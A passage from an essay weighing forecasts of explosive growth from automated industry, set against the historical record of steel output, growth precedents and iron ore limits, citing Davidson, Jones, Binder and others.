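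Davidson and Hadshar are right to trust the second method less, because the $240,000 is what the work is worth while workers are scarce. As robots multiplied, the value of an hour's labour would fall, and a robot would take longer to pay for itself even though it was no harder to build. Binder's tables avoid this problem because they count the goods that go into each machine. The first method is cruder than Binder's but has the same basis, so their agreement on roughly a year is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be.

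They also expect growth to speed up as factories learn. They guess from cost data in related industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. This speedup would offset some of the delays in Binder's fixed-technology model, though learning in chemical plants and solar panels may be a poor guide to robots.

### How much the missing precedent matters

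No large economy has ever grown by 30% a year, let alone 100%. Davidson argues that world growth has risen about tenfold, from roughly 0.3% to 3% a year, so another tenfold rise should not seem absurd. Jones objects that the ratio depends on a very uncertain early figure. If ancient growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. The record more reliably shows an increase of about three percentage points. Davidson replies that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth as absurd because growth had only ever risen by a fraction of a point, and would have been wrong.

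Both arguments base forecasts on a few growth rates. It is more useful to ask what we would have seen in the twentieth century if automation could make growth fast. Nobody could manufacture workers then, so steel output would have grown slowly whether or not robots could double it every year now. The lack of a precedent is therefore weak evidence about how fast an automated economy could grow.

Countries with plenty of spare workers provide the closest test. Japan, the Soviet Union and China could all move millions of people off farms, and their steel output grew by 13% to 17% a year over a decade or more. If a shortage of labour had been the only obstacle to yearly doubling, their output should have grown faster. But they consumed at least half of what they made, and much of their investment went into housing and roads. Their record fits the earlier example, in which an economy that invested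 45% of its output could add capital at only 10% a year. This suggests that cheap workers would not be enough unless owners also put most of their output into machines that make machines, which no society has done for long.

Hammond thinks China is also a weak precedent because it grew from a low base by copying what richer countries had already done. He compares faster growth in a rich country to a car that goes from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds. This is a strong objection to forecasts that depend on new inventions, but Binder's calculation assumes none. Building more copies of known steelworks is much closer to what China did, although China needed ore and machinery from the rest of the world.

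Jones's worry about adjustment applies more directly. Owners of old plants and workers with old skills usually try to block what replaces them, and governments already struggle to help displaced workers at ordinary growth rates. The lack of precedent matters a good deal here, because automation would not change who votes, owns land or sits on a court. Nor would it change investors who build too little or planners who order too much.

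Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against placing much confidence in that estimate because their models have never been tested anywhere near such growth rates. The historical evidence would justify different odds for different stages of growth. Apart from the robots, China has already done roughly what a first doubling of industry in about five years would require, but doubling every year for a decade would require several things that nobody has done.

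After nine annual doublings, a single year's steel would also weigh more than the world's known iron ore resources, a little over 800 billion tonnes. Jones finds a decade of growth at 30% a year more plausible than sustained growth. In that decade steelmakers would make about 102,000 Mt, close to the 107,000 Mt needed to give everyone now alive as much steel as people in rich countries have. That output is also slightly more than the 88,000 Mt of iron in today's ore reserves.
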